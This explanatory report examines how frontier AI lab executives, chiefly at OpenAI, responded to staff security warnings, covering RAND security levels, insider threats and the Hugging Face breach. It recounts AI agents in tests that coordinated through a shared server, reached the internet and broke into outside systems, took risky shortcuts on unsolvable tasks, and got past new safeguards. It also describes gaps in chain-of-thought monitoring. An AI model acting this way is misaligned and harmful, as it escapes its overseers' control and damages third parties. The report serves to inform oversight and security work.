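# How AI lab executives respond to security warnings from their own staff

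## What AI labs must protect, and who decides on a security warning

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Its assets are attractive to criminals, competitors and foreign governments, and its employees are well placed to notice when one is poorly protected. An employee gives a security warning by telling someone with authority that the lab does not adequately protect an asset or system. Staff at OpenAI were giving such warnings before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a November 2026 Reuters story published by NDTV. The response to a warning depends a good deal on who decides, and on how that person rates the asset and the likely attacker.

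### The assets

Model weights are the numerical values that determine how a trained model behaves, so anyone who copies them has the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explained their value in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* by comparing the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief pays only the running cost. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that anyone with stolen weights can also remove the safety training the lab added before release. The risk of theft doesn't apply to models whose weights the lab has already published.

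Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a lab train better models or train them more cheaply. They are harder to guard than weights. The weights of a large model fill terabytes, so a lab can keep them on a few machines and watch for large transfers. A training method may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A stolen method can improve every later model the thief trains, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

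Many of these methods are in the lab's source code. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access to it could read details of sensitive projects unrelated to their work, according to the people who spoke to Reuters. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights.

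A lab also holds its users' data, including conversations they may have told nobody about. In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a bug to OpenAI that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. OpenAI fixed the bug, according to a New York Times article that DT Next carried.

Finally, labs must secure the test environment, or sandbox, the isolated computer system in which they try out a model before release. It has to keep intruders out and the model in. This isolation failed at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. During tests of hacking skill, several models exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems, OpenAI reported that August. One of those organisations was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. The New York Times reported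 that Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed cases in which their models escaped from tests and attacked outside computers.

### The attackers and RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that a system at each level can probably stop. The table below gives the figures from RAND's definitions of the classes, and the last column gives an example attacker for each.

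| Level | Resources of the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist who fires the same crude attack at thousands of companies |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker looking for any firm that has left a known flaw open |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | A disgruntled researcher who copies files before leaving |
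| SL4 | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | A foreign intelligence agency on one of its routine operations |
| SL5 | About 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A leading cyber power that has made this theft a top national priority |

The SL3 row includes insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages. RAND put insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures differ. An insider may also be working for a state. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee whom prosecutors had accused of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

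RAND listed the measures it considered the minimum for each level. At SL1 these are ordinary precautions such as multifactor authentication. At SL2 the lab keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme and software that lets authorised staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy. At SL4 the hardware itself limits outgoing data, and SL5 requires a completely isolated network behind eight independent layers of security.

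Some of the measures concern how the company is managed. RAND's list for SL3 includes a programme for staff to report security risks and a risk register, which is a running list of the weaknesses an organisation knows it has. A lab without a working way to take in warnings therefore misses part of the SL3 benchmark, however good its encryption. At SL4, the security team must have the power to refuse requests from other parts of the company to compromise on security.

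RAND's security levels poorly fit the case of a model that acts outside its instructions, because RAND built them around the theft of weights and left other parts of AI security out of scope. A lab could protect its weights at SL3 and still use a sandbox that a model could escape. Thiergart proposed treating AI models as a new type of insider. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a June 2026 essay, made the same point about models that a lab uses internally, which might try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

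### Where the labs stand

In the most recent estimate, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

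Earlier estimates are similar. In May 2025 Thiergart said that, by her own estimation, most frontier labs were between the end of SL2 and a solid SL3, with a few starting on SL4 measures and some far lower. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* described the labs as broadly equivalent to SL3. These judgements are anonymous or come from outsiders, and RAND never meant its benchmarks as a certification standard, so a difference of half a level means little. But Anthropic itself acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report, according to the Free Press Journal, that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques. It added that no leading developer had reached the level required, and that it was investing in stronger safeguards.

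If the estimates are right, the two labs can stop many criminals but probably not a determined intelligence service. How much of this executives could change depends on the security level. The press release for RAND's first report listed several priority measures, including reducing the number of people with access to the weights. RAND (2024) found that none was widely in use and that all were feasible within a year. Two years later, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) set out 262 controls for that level and estimated that the work would take six to 12 months. Whether a lab falls short of SL3 therefore depends largely on what it assigns its engineers to do.

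An executive who is warned that a foreign state could steal the model weights may agree and still be unable to order a complete fix. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5, the highest level, was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026, is only the first revision of a standard for it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs on the present path will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Rosen noted that higher levels also slow labs down, because they require labs to cut systems off from outside networks and let fewer employees see sensitive work.

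### Who decides

An employee usually takes a warning first to their line manager, who can order a repair within the team. If the weakness is outside the team, the security team has to judge whether it is real and how serious it is. The chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for a company's security, is in charge of the security team. A repair that delays a release or takes many engineers off other work generally needs the agreement of other senior executives. The board of directors oversees all of these executives, including the CISO.

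Job titles alone do not show who makes security decisions in practice. OpenAI employees told the New York Times in September 2026, in an article carried by DT Next, that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its CISO, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. They said Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. Brockman's own writing is consistent with their account. In *The Defender's Window*, he described how OpenAI was defending itself after the Hugging Face incident. Its models check new code for flaws, sort the first security alerts and search for ways in, while the company also invests in ordinary controls such as network isolation. The post shows that Brockman speaks for the strategy, but not who accepted or turned down any particular warning.

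The people in the chain also change. Stuckey joined in October 2024, so warnings from 2023 went to others. Two people told Reuters that by November 2026, an internal initiative to secure the company's systems had come under Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development. One said Sottiaux had moved a quarter of the production engineers to security infrastructure in August. Few CISOs could reassign so many people on their own authority, but the arrangement puts one executive in charge of both the products and the security work that may delay them.

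Warnings sometimes skip levels of management. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives about poor monitoring of model tests, according to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*.

Executives also decide who else learns of a security problem. After a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum in early 2023, the executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI. Two people familiar with the incident said in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), another New York Times story, that the executives made this choice because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and because they believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The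 executives therefore judged for themselves whether the theft concerned national security.

### Security warnings and concerns about users

Employees also worry about how a model affects the people who use it. If a researcher finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the remedy is to change the model or how the lab offers it. A security warning, such as a report that a colleague has a copy of the weights on a laptop, calls for controlling access instead.

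Safety and security overlap in at least two areas, theft and testing. Labs keep versions of their models without safeguards for research and evaluation, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes, and a thief who obtained one would have a model that the lab considered unfit for the public. In testing, a model that behaves badly can do damage if its sandbox is weak. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats monitoring and containment together with alignment, the work of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. An employee who warns about the monitoring of tests may therefore need to deal with both the safety team and the security team, and should find out which will respond.

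### The steps a warning can take

1. The employee notices a weakness and decides whether to speak. Fear of retaliation may weigh on the choice: dismissal, demotion, loss of equity or other harm that a company does to an employee for reporting.
2. The line manager or the security team checks the warning, and either repairs the weakness or passes the matter up.
3. The CISO and other senior executives weigh the repair against its cost, which may include a later release. If they leave the weakness in place, a proper risk acceptance records that decision and the name of the person who made it.
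4. The employee, or a manager who agrees, may take the warning to a higher authority when a lower one has not resolved it. This is escalation, and inside the company it ends with the board.
5. An internal channel, the company's formal route for reporting concerns outside the line of management, offers a way round a manager who will not listen. An employee can turn to it before or after the board.
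6. Outside the company, the employee can go to a regulator or another authority, or to the public. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger by any of these routes, the internal channel included. A non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which a person promises not to criticise the company, may make an employee hesitate here, and how far the law protects someone who speaks anyway depends on what they report and to whom.

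## What OpenAI staff warned of, and what executives did

The best-documented security warnings at a frontier lab come from OpenAI's staff. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from investigations published by the New York Times in September 2026 and Reuters that November. Both relied largely on anonymous sources, although the Times also saw internal messages. OpenAI has given its own account of the Hugging Face breach, and a court filing by prosecutors describes an alleged case of spying. There is so much material on OpenAI partly because its models have caused many incidents, so having less on another lab doesn't prove that its security is better.

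### Complaints about code, documents and tools

Employees first warned OpenAI's top leaders and board about security before ChatGPT launched, according to five people Reuters interviewed for a story carried by NDTV. The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology with relative ease. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. People whose proposals fail often form that impression, but Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, expressed the same view publicly. He wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense.

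One complaint was that the shared code repository showed too much to anyone with access. Its size and disorder may once have been enough to stop an intruder, but AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through tasks on their own, can now search that much material quickly. The weakness therefore became more serious even if nobody changed the repository. An executive who had accepted it in 2022 would have needed to reconsider by 2026.

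Employees also worried that a determined intruder might find OpenAI's research documentation, much of which the company kept on GitHub, a service that stores code, and Slack, a workplace messaging service. OpenAI and one of the five people said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

Finally, three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not done regular security reviews of its internal tools, which include the sandboxes where researchers test new models. Staff often modified a tool for their own work, and nobody consistently checked whether the change had created a vulnerability. OpenAI replied that it now conducts regular reviews and has a strong approach to security under Stuckey, its CISO.

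The evidence for this period comes from the memories of unnamed people. Reuters gave no date for most of the complaints, and OpenAI gave none for the new access limits or the start of the reviews. Executives may have made these changes because staff had asked for them, or, just as possibly, years later for another reason. OpenAI made one early repair because an outsider stole details of its technology in 2023, the year the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about Chinese infiltration. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the company said it had found and fixed the underlying problem.

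### The e-mails about test monitoring

The evidence is stronger for the warning most relevant to the Hugging Face breach. Some months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests of their abilities. New York Times reporters saw the emails, according to the article in DT Next. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would be released on time. The two employees said the company added no security protocols afterwards.

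Two employees told the Times that staff had spent months raising concerns about testing. The reporters also saw messages in which employees asked about vulnerabilities in the kind of software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. The employees said that each time the company either brushed the questions aside or acted too slowly, which implies that it did act on some of them.

The Times did not name the executives who answered or give exact dates. Outsiders therefore can't tell who accepted the risk, whether anyone recorded the decision, or whether the security team had advised otherwise. The newspaper has sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies, and it disclosed the lawsuit in the article.

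The executives reportedly gave a reason for going ahead anyway, and did not claim that the employees were wrong about the monitoring.

### What OpenAI noticed before the breach

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a long technical report and a shorter post about the incident. Both describe signs of trouble that people in the company saw weeks before the models reached Hugging Face.

In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal server meant to supply them with software packages. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet, which they were not supposed to do. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that around that time an internal team saw an agent using these notes and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

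On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking skill and worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

A week later the agents used the server so heavily that it went down. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it, and they took it offline. They removed the shared password that had given the agents access, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the server. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

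Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to their test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI first found evidence that the intruder was its own models.

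Some people at OpenAI had seen part of the problem more than six weeks before the breach, and others had seen it two weeks before, but the information did not reach everyone who needed it. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June. On 5 July, the leaders responsible for the response were deciding whether the tests could resume, and OpenAI wrote that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to them.

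OpenAI accepts some of the blame. It wrote in the technical report that certain early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The shorter post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have" instead of "could have" and names weak escalation as one of the causes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

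It is less clear whether anyone gave a security warning in May or June. The team that saw the notes may have told a manager about them, or may have thought they were just a curiosity. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how its processes had affected the response.

OpenAI gave two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to its offices for six days, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they studied only how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. The observation in May, the alert in June and the response on 5 July all came earlier, so an auditor who wants to know how managers handled them has to start from OpenAI's own account.

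### Would the measures have prevented the breach?

The two employees had written about the monitoring of tests, and OpenAI has since confirmed a gap in that monitoring. Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes as it works) for signs of misconduct. They covered many of the company's large training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but they did not run on the tests that led to the breach.

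OpenAI also estimated that if its current monitoring system had been running at the time, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, which is long enough to stop a test. On this evidence, the employees were right about the weakness, and the kind of remedy they had in mind might well have worked.

OpenAI is the only source for that estimate, and it ran its late-August system over the old data, after improving the monitors' ability to spot exactly this sort of behaviour. A monitor installed in the spring, when nobody had seen a group of agents organise itself like this, would probably have missed more.

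The other reason is that an alert does not stop a test by itself. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert and competent people investigated it, but they let the test continue. Better monitoring would have prevented the breach only if somebody had the authority to stop the test and a rule requiring them to use it. OpenAI has since written a rule that responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The alert of 27 June was not a false alarm, so a rule like this would probably have stopped that test if it had applied.

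It is less clear whether regular security reviews of the internal tools would have helped. OpenAI wrote in the post that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in another company's software, and that it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. An ordinary review looks for known flaws and bad settings, so it could easily have missed these. It might have caught the shared password, though. OpenAI had deliberately given the same password to many workloads, and the agents used it for their first message board without needing to exploit a flaw. A reviewer could usefully have asked why separate tests had a common place to write files.

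Dividing up the code repository would not have helped stop the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents did not get out through the repository.

The test itself was part of the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. The agents kept trying to solve them, and some took increasingly risky approaches. Dropping the tasks that no model could solve would have removed much of the reason to cheat, however secure the sandbox was.

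### How OpenAI received outside researchers

Outside researchers also reported weaknesses to OpenAI in the same months, and their cases are easier to check because they have spoken under their own names.

In late July 2026, soon after the breach, researchers at Hacktron, a small security company, used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI through an employee's account. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that they got from a flaw in OpenAI's public discussion forum to its internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They proposed one harmless change there to prove they had access, then stopped. Plumb also notes that a single large repository does not isolate projects from one another as separate repositories do. The employees had complained about this for years.

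Accounts differ on how much the hackers could have taken. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Wall Street Journal that the repository holds the company's algorithmic secrets, though they did not think it contained the model weights, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*. OpenAI told Reuters that the repository does not hold all of its code and holds no critical details of its models. OpenAI's review of the intrusion found only "limited reads" of code changes and of data describing private repositories.

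Stuckey wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, according to copies of the messages that the Times saw. "We just felt like they were angry at us," said Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron, as quoted in DT Next. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. The company said it had revoked the affected log-in tokens and narrowed what such tokens could do, and it thanked the researchers.

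In September, the Objective-See Foundation submitted the chat-history bug through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the foundation, said the report stalled there and reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company directly. He described them all as responsive. OpenAI mentioned the fix in its release notes without giving details and paid $500, which Wardle considered low for such a serious flaw.

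OpenAI says it acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported, and the Hacktron repair supports this. The researchers say the company disregarded them at first, which the Objective-See report supports. Stuckey deserves credit for answering Wardle quickly, but a reporting system that depends on knowing someone inside the company will miss reports from people without such a contact.

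The outsiders had an advantage over the employees who wrote about monitoring because they could show a working attack, which an engineer could fix and consider resolved. The employees warned of something that might go wrong later, and the remedy would have slowed the tests. Two cases are too few to prove that this explains why the warnings were treated differently, but an employee who can demonstrate a weakness safely and with permission has a good reason to do so.

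### What OpenAI changed after the breach

In the days after 20 July, OpenAI stopped the hacking tests, shut down the family of internal research models that had driven most of the attack, and locked away their weights. By late August it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The company acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

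In September, Brockman spoke on the record about the largest shift of staff. Mint quoted him as saying that after the July incidents, the company took a quarter of its production engineers and told them "all your projects are on hold". They then found and fixed a number of serious problems. His account confirms what an unnamed person told Reuters about August. It also suggests that OpenAI had engineers who could have found these problems earlier but had assigned them to other work.

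OpenAI also now requires its chain-of-thought monitors to run during all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model uses tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach. The two employees' e-mails had been about nearly the same thing.

In the second half of September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had broken through the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review of older data had found further cases nobody had noticed. It announced a pause in training its most advanced models. The Times reported that on 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. AFP gave a slightly different reason in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, reporting that OpenAI considered the model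 unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions. On 29 September OpenAI still launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different and much cheaper model.

On October 13, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had been working at OpenAI as an engineer. Prosecutors charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reproduces a surveillance video still from the charging document that shows a man looking behind the television where the device was. Reuters reported that, according to the court filing, Alfozan was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. No court has yet tested these accusations, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

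Several former employees told Reuters that the discovery of the device did not surprise them. Most of the alleged conduct has little to do with their old complaints, since restricting access to code would not stop someone from bringing a recorder into a meeting room. One exception is the filing's allegation that Alfozan used an AI tool meant for staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Employees had complained for years that too many people had access to too much, and a search tool like this makes that access more useful to an insider.

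At the start of November, after Reuters had asked for comment on its story, OpenAI announced its next "internal security sprint". It plans to work with Cathedral Systems, a security start-up whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences. The company also said, in a statement reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, that it would more than quadruple its rewards for critical bugs and pay up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional findings.

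### OpenAI's replies

In reply to the Times in September, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company was committed to safety, took any security report or concern seriously, and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said it was continuing to develop its security practices as models became more capable, but recognised "a need to move faster". It had slowed some AI development and was changing how it secures research and testing.

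In November, another spokesperson, Elana Widmann, responded to Reuters about the employees' view that management had not acted. She said that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said the company takes its responsibility to protect its technology, data and people seriously, and called this protection a matter of national importance. She also said the recent actions "show that program doing its job" by identifying risks and responding decisively, and that OpenAI would keep strengthening its defences.

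In the published quotations, neither of them disputes that employees gave the warnings or that executives answered the e-mails as the Times described. Widmann's argument is about the present state of the programme, which could be working well in November 2026 even if it failed the people who wrote to executives earlier that year.

### Did warnings or incidents move the company?

One way to test this is to set each dated action beside the incident and the staff concern that came before it.

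| OpenAI's action (2026) | Incident shortly before | Known staff concern before |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July: takes the server offline and rebuilds it | Agents cause an outage on 4 July | A team sees forbidden internet access in late May |
| 20–25 July: stops the tests and shuts down the internal research models behind most of the attack | Alerts on 19 July, then the link to Hugging Face | E-mails on test monitoring, months earlier |
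| August: moves a quarter of production engineers, pauses some training | Hugging Face breach and Hacktron's intrusion, both in July | The same e-mails, and complaints about internal tools over several years |
| Late September: pauses training of its most advanced models | A model gets past the new safeguards | Months of questions about testing |
| 28 September: shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The same failure, disclosed the week before | Researchers' concerns about this model |
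| Early November: plans a security sprint, raises bug bounties | Alfozan's arrest in October | The complaints Reuters was asking about |

OpenAI's actions came much sooner after the incidents than after the warnings from staff. The company responded to the July outage within a day, and to the Hugging Face breach within a day of discovering its part in it. Employees had been complaining about internal tools for years and about test monitoring for months. None of the large measures came before July, which suggests that the warnings alone were not enough to prompt them.

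The timing doesn't prove that staff warnings caused these changes, and OpenAI had other reasons to act. It said it was strengthening its safeguards in response to the breach "and, separately, the capabilities of our upcoming Astra model". A lab about to finish a model with dangerous hacking skills might have tightened security that summer anyway. In November the company also faced a forthcoming news story, and it announced its sprint after the reporters had called.

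The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI executives acted on staff warnings. According to the Times, executives gave up a release after researchers raised concerns, though they had earlier refused even to delay one. But this happened two months after the breach and days after another failure, while officials and the press were watching. It shows that a staff warning could stop a launch at OpenAI in September 2026, but it is weak evidence of how executives treated warnings that spring.

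The earlier warnings may still have had some effect on what OpenAI did once it decided to act. The August rules extend monitoring to the tests that the two employees had worried about, and OpenAI says it now reviews the internal tools that others had complained about. If staff had already explained where the weak points were, executives had less to work out after the breach. This influence is plausible, but OpenAI has confirmed only that incidents determined when it acted.

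### Dismissals and official inquiries

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A few days earlier David Robinson, a key figure on the company's Safety Systems team, had resigned and written in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News.

The three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissal was discouraging open disagreement about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which the company itself had brought in to investigate the breach. He said that talking to METR was his job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety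 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found clear violations of the policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns, and that the company has never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also said that they would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes and were finalising contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* carries the full statement. OpenAI said that it generally keeps employment matters private and did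 not publish the investigation's findings, so outsiders cannot judge which side is right. The dispute concerns how the three handled information, and neither side says that the three had warned of a particular weakness in OpenAI's security.

Officials may find out more than reporters could. In the last week of August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents, Axios reported. Reuters wrote that local and federal officials, including the White House, were also scrutinizing the breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, has opened a broad investigation into artificial intelligence, according to The Straits Times.

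The state inquiries are the best prospect for learning what executives knew, because a subpoena can compel a company to produce employees' e-mails and executives' replies. An investigator who obtained them could establish who wrote them and when, and could ask for any risk acceptance that went with them. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised access linked to its systems, according to Geo News, although it says that a notice does not always mean that its models accessed confidential information.

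## What is known about Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

At OpenAI, New York Times reporters saw a security warning from staff and learned how executives responded to it. The evidence on the other frontier labs comes instead from anonymous interviews, court cases, break-ins by outsiders and the companies' own admissions. Any of these may reveal weak security, but a breach does not prove that an employee had warned of it. Whether the other labs had similar gaps is therefore easier to establish than whether their executives also delayed acting on warnings.

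### What lab employees told Gladstone AI in 2024

Gladstone AI, a company that advises US federal agencies, made an early attempt to collect such concerns from several labs at once. The State Department commissioned Gladstone's report, which came out in March 2024. The company spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*.

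Gladstone wrote that many technical staff privately thought security at many frontier labs was "inadequate to resist" a sustained attempt by a sophisticated attacker to steal intellectual property, such as the labs' models. One person worried that their lab could not contain a human-level AI system, which it expected to build soon. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told TIME that many of those who shared concerns thought they would lose influence over later decisions if they went public.

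The Washington Times (2024) added that June that Gladstone had heard of researchers working on their laptops in a nearby Starbucks, and of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. One insider also described a security official telling an AI worker at the same lab that the lab was not concerned about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model had appeared that resembled its own work. This is poor reasoning, since a thief has reason to hide what he took, and a stolen training method need not produce a model that looks like the original.

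Of the exchanges in the published interviews, that conversation comes closest to a warning and a reply. The account is third-hand, because the insider told Gladstone and Gladstone told the newspaper.

There are other reasons for caution. TIME did not report how many of the 200 experts worked at labs or how Gladstone chose them. Harris described his company as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers would avoid catastrophe, and people with such doubts had more reason to talk than contented colleagues. Gladstone withheld the names of the labs to protect its sources, so no lab could answer specific complaints, and readers can't tell whether the worst examples came from four companies or one. Gladstone was also arguing for government action. Edouard Harris, the chief technology officer, claimed that American AI work was being stolen "on a routine basis", which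 goes well beyond what the published interviews establish.

A federal judge has since set out a useful test for anonymous testimony, in an unrelated privacy suit against WhatsApp. She dismissed the suit because it relied on unnamed whistleblowers without explaining how they knew what they claimed, according to the National Law Review's *ANONYMOUS AND UNSUBSTANTIATED* (2026). The plaintiffs could keep their informants anonymous but had to give basic facts showing first-hand knowledge or some other reliable basis. An account from someone who saw a colleague running a model on an unsupervised laptop could pass that test, but a general judgement that labs are insecure would need more support.

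Google DeepMind told The Washington Times that it took security seriously and that safety had always been a core element of its work. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper. The State Department said that Gladstone's assessment did not necessarily represent the government's views.

The central judgement has still held up fairly well. In August 2026 Anthropic admitted that it could not stop the most capable attackers, which is close to what the unnamed staff had said two years earlier. But the interviews describe the labs as they were in early 2024. The five people who later spoke to Reuters discussed only OpenAI, so their accounts cannot update Gladstone's description of the other labs.

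### Anthropic

Anthropic says that most of its recent security work came before the test incidents it disclosed in July 2026. According to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team concluded in early April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that ordinary access controls could not handle, and new infrastructure was appearing quickly.

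The security team then directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of model training, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Among other changes, the company cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

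The timing matters because OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers only after the Hugging Face breach. If Anthropic's account is accurate, its executives made a considerable sacrifice because their own security staff judged it necessary. But Anthropic is the only source for the account, and published it after its models had caused trouble, when it had an obvious interest in showing foresight. A security team with the authority to redirect the company is also in a much stronger position than a researcher whose manager disagrees. The post does not mention a warning from an individual employee, so it doesn't show how Anthropic would treat one.

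Anthropic wrote of the April effort that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those that outside organisations ran on its behalf. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of hacking skill. The models were running without their usual safeguards in a third party's test environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic began the investigation that found these incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident.

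On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

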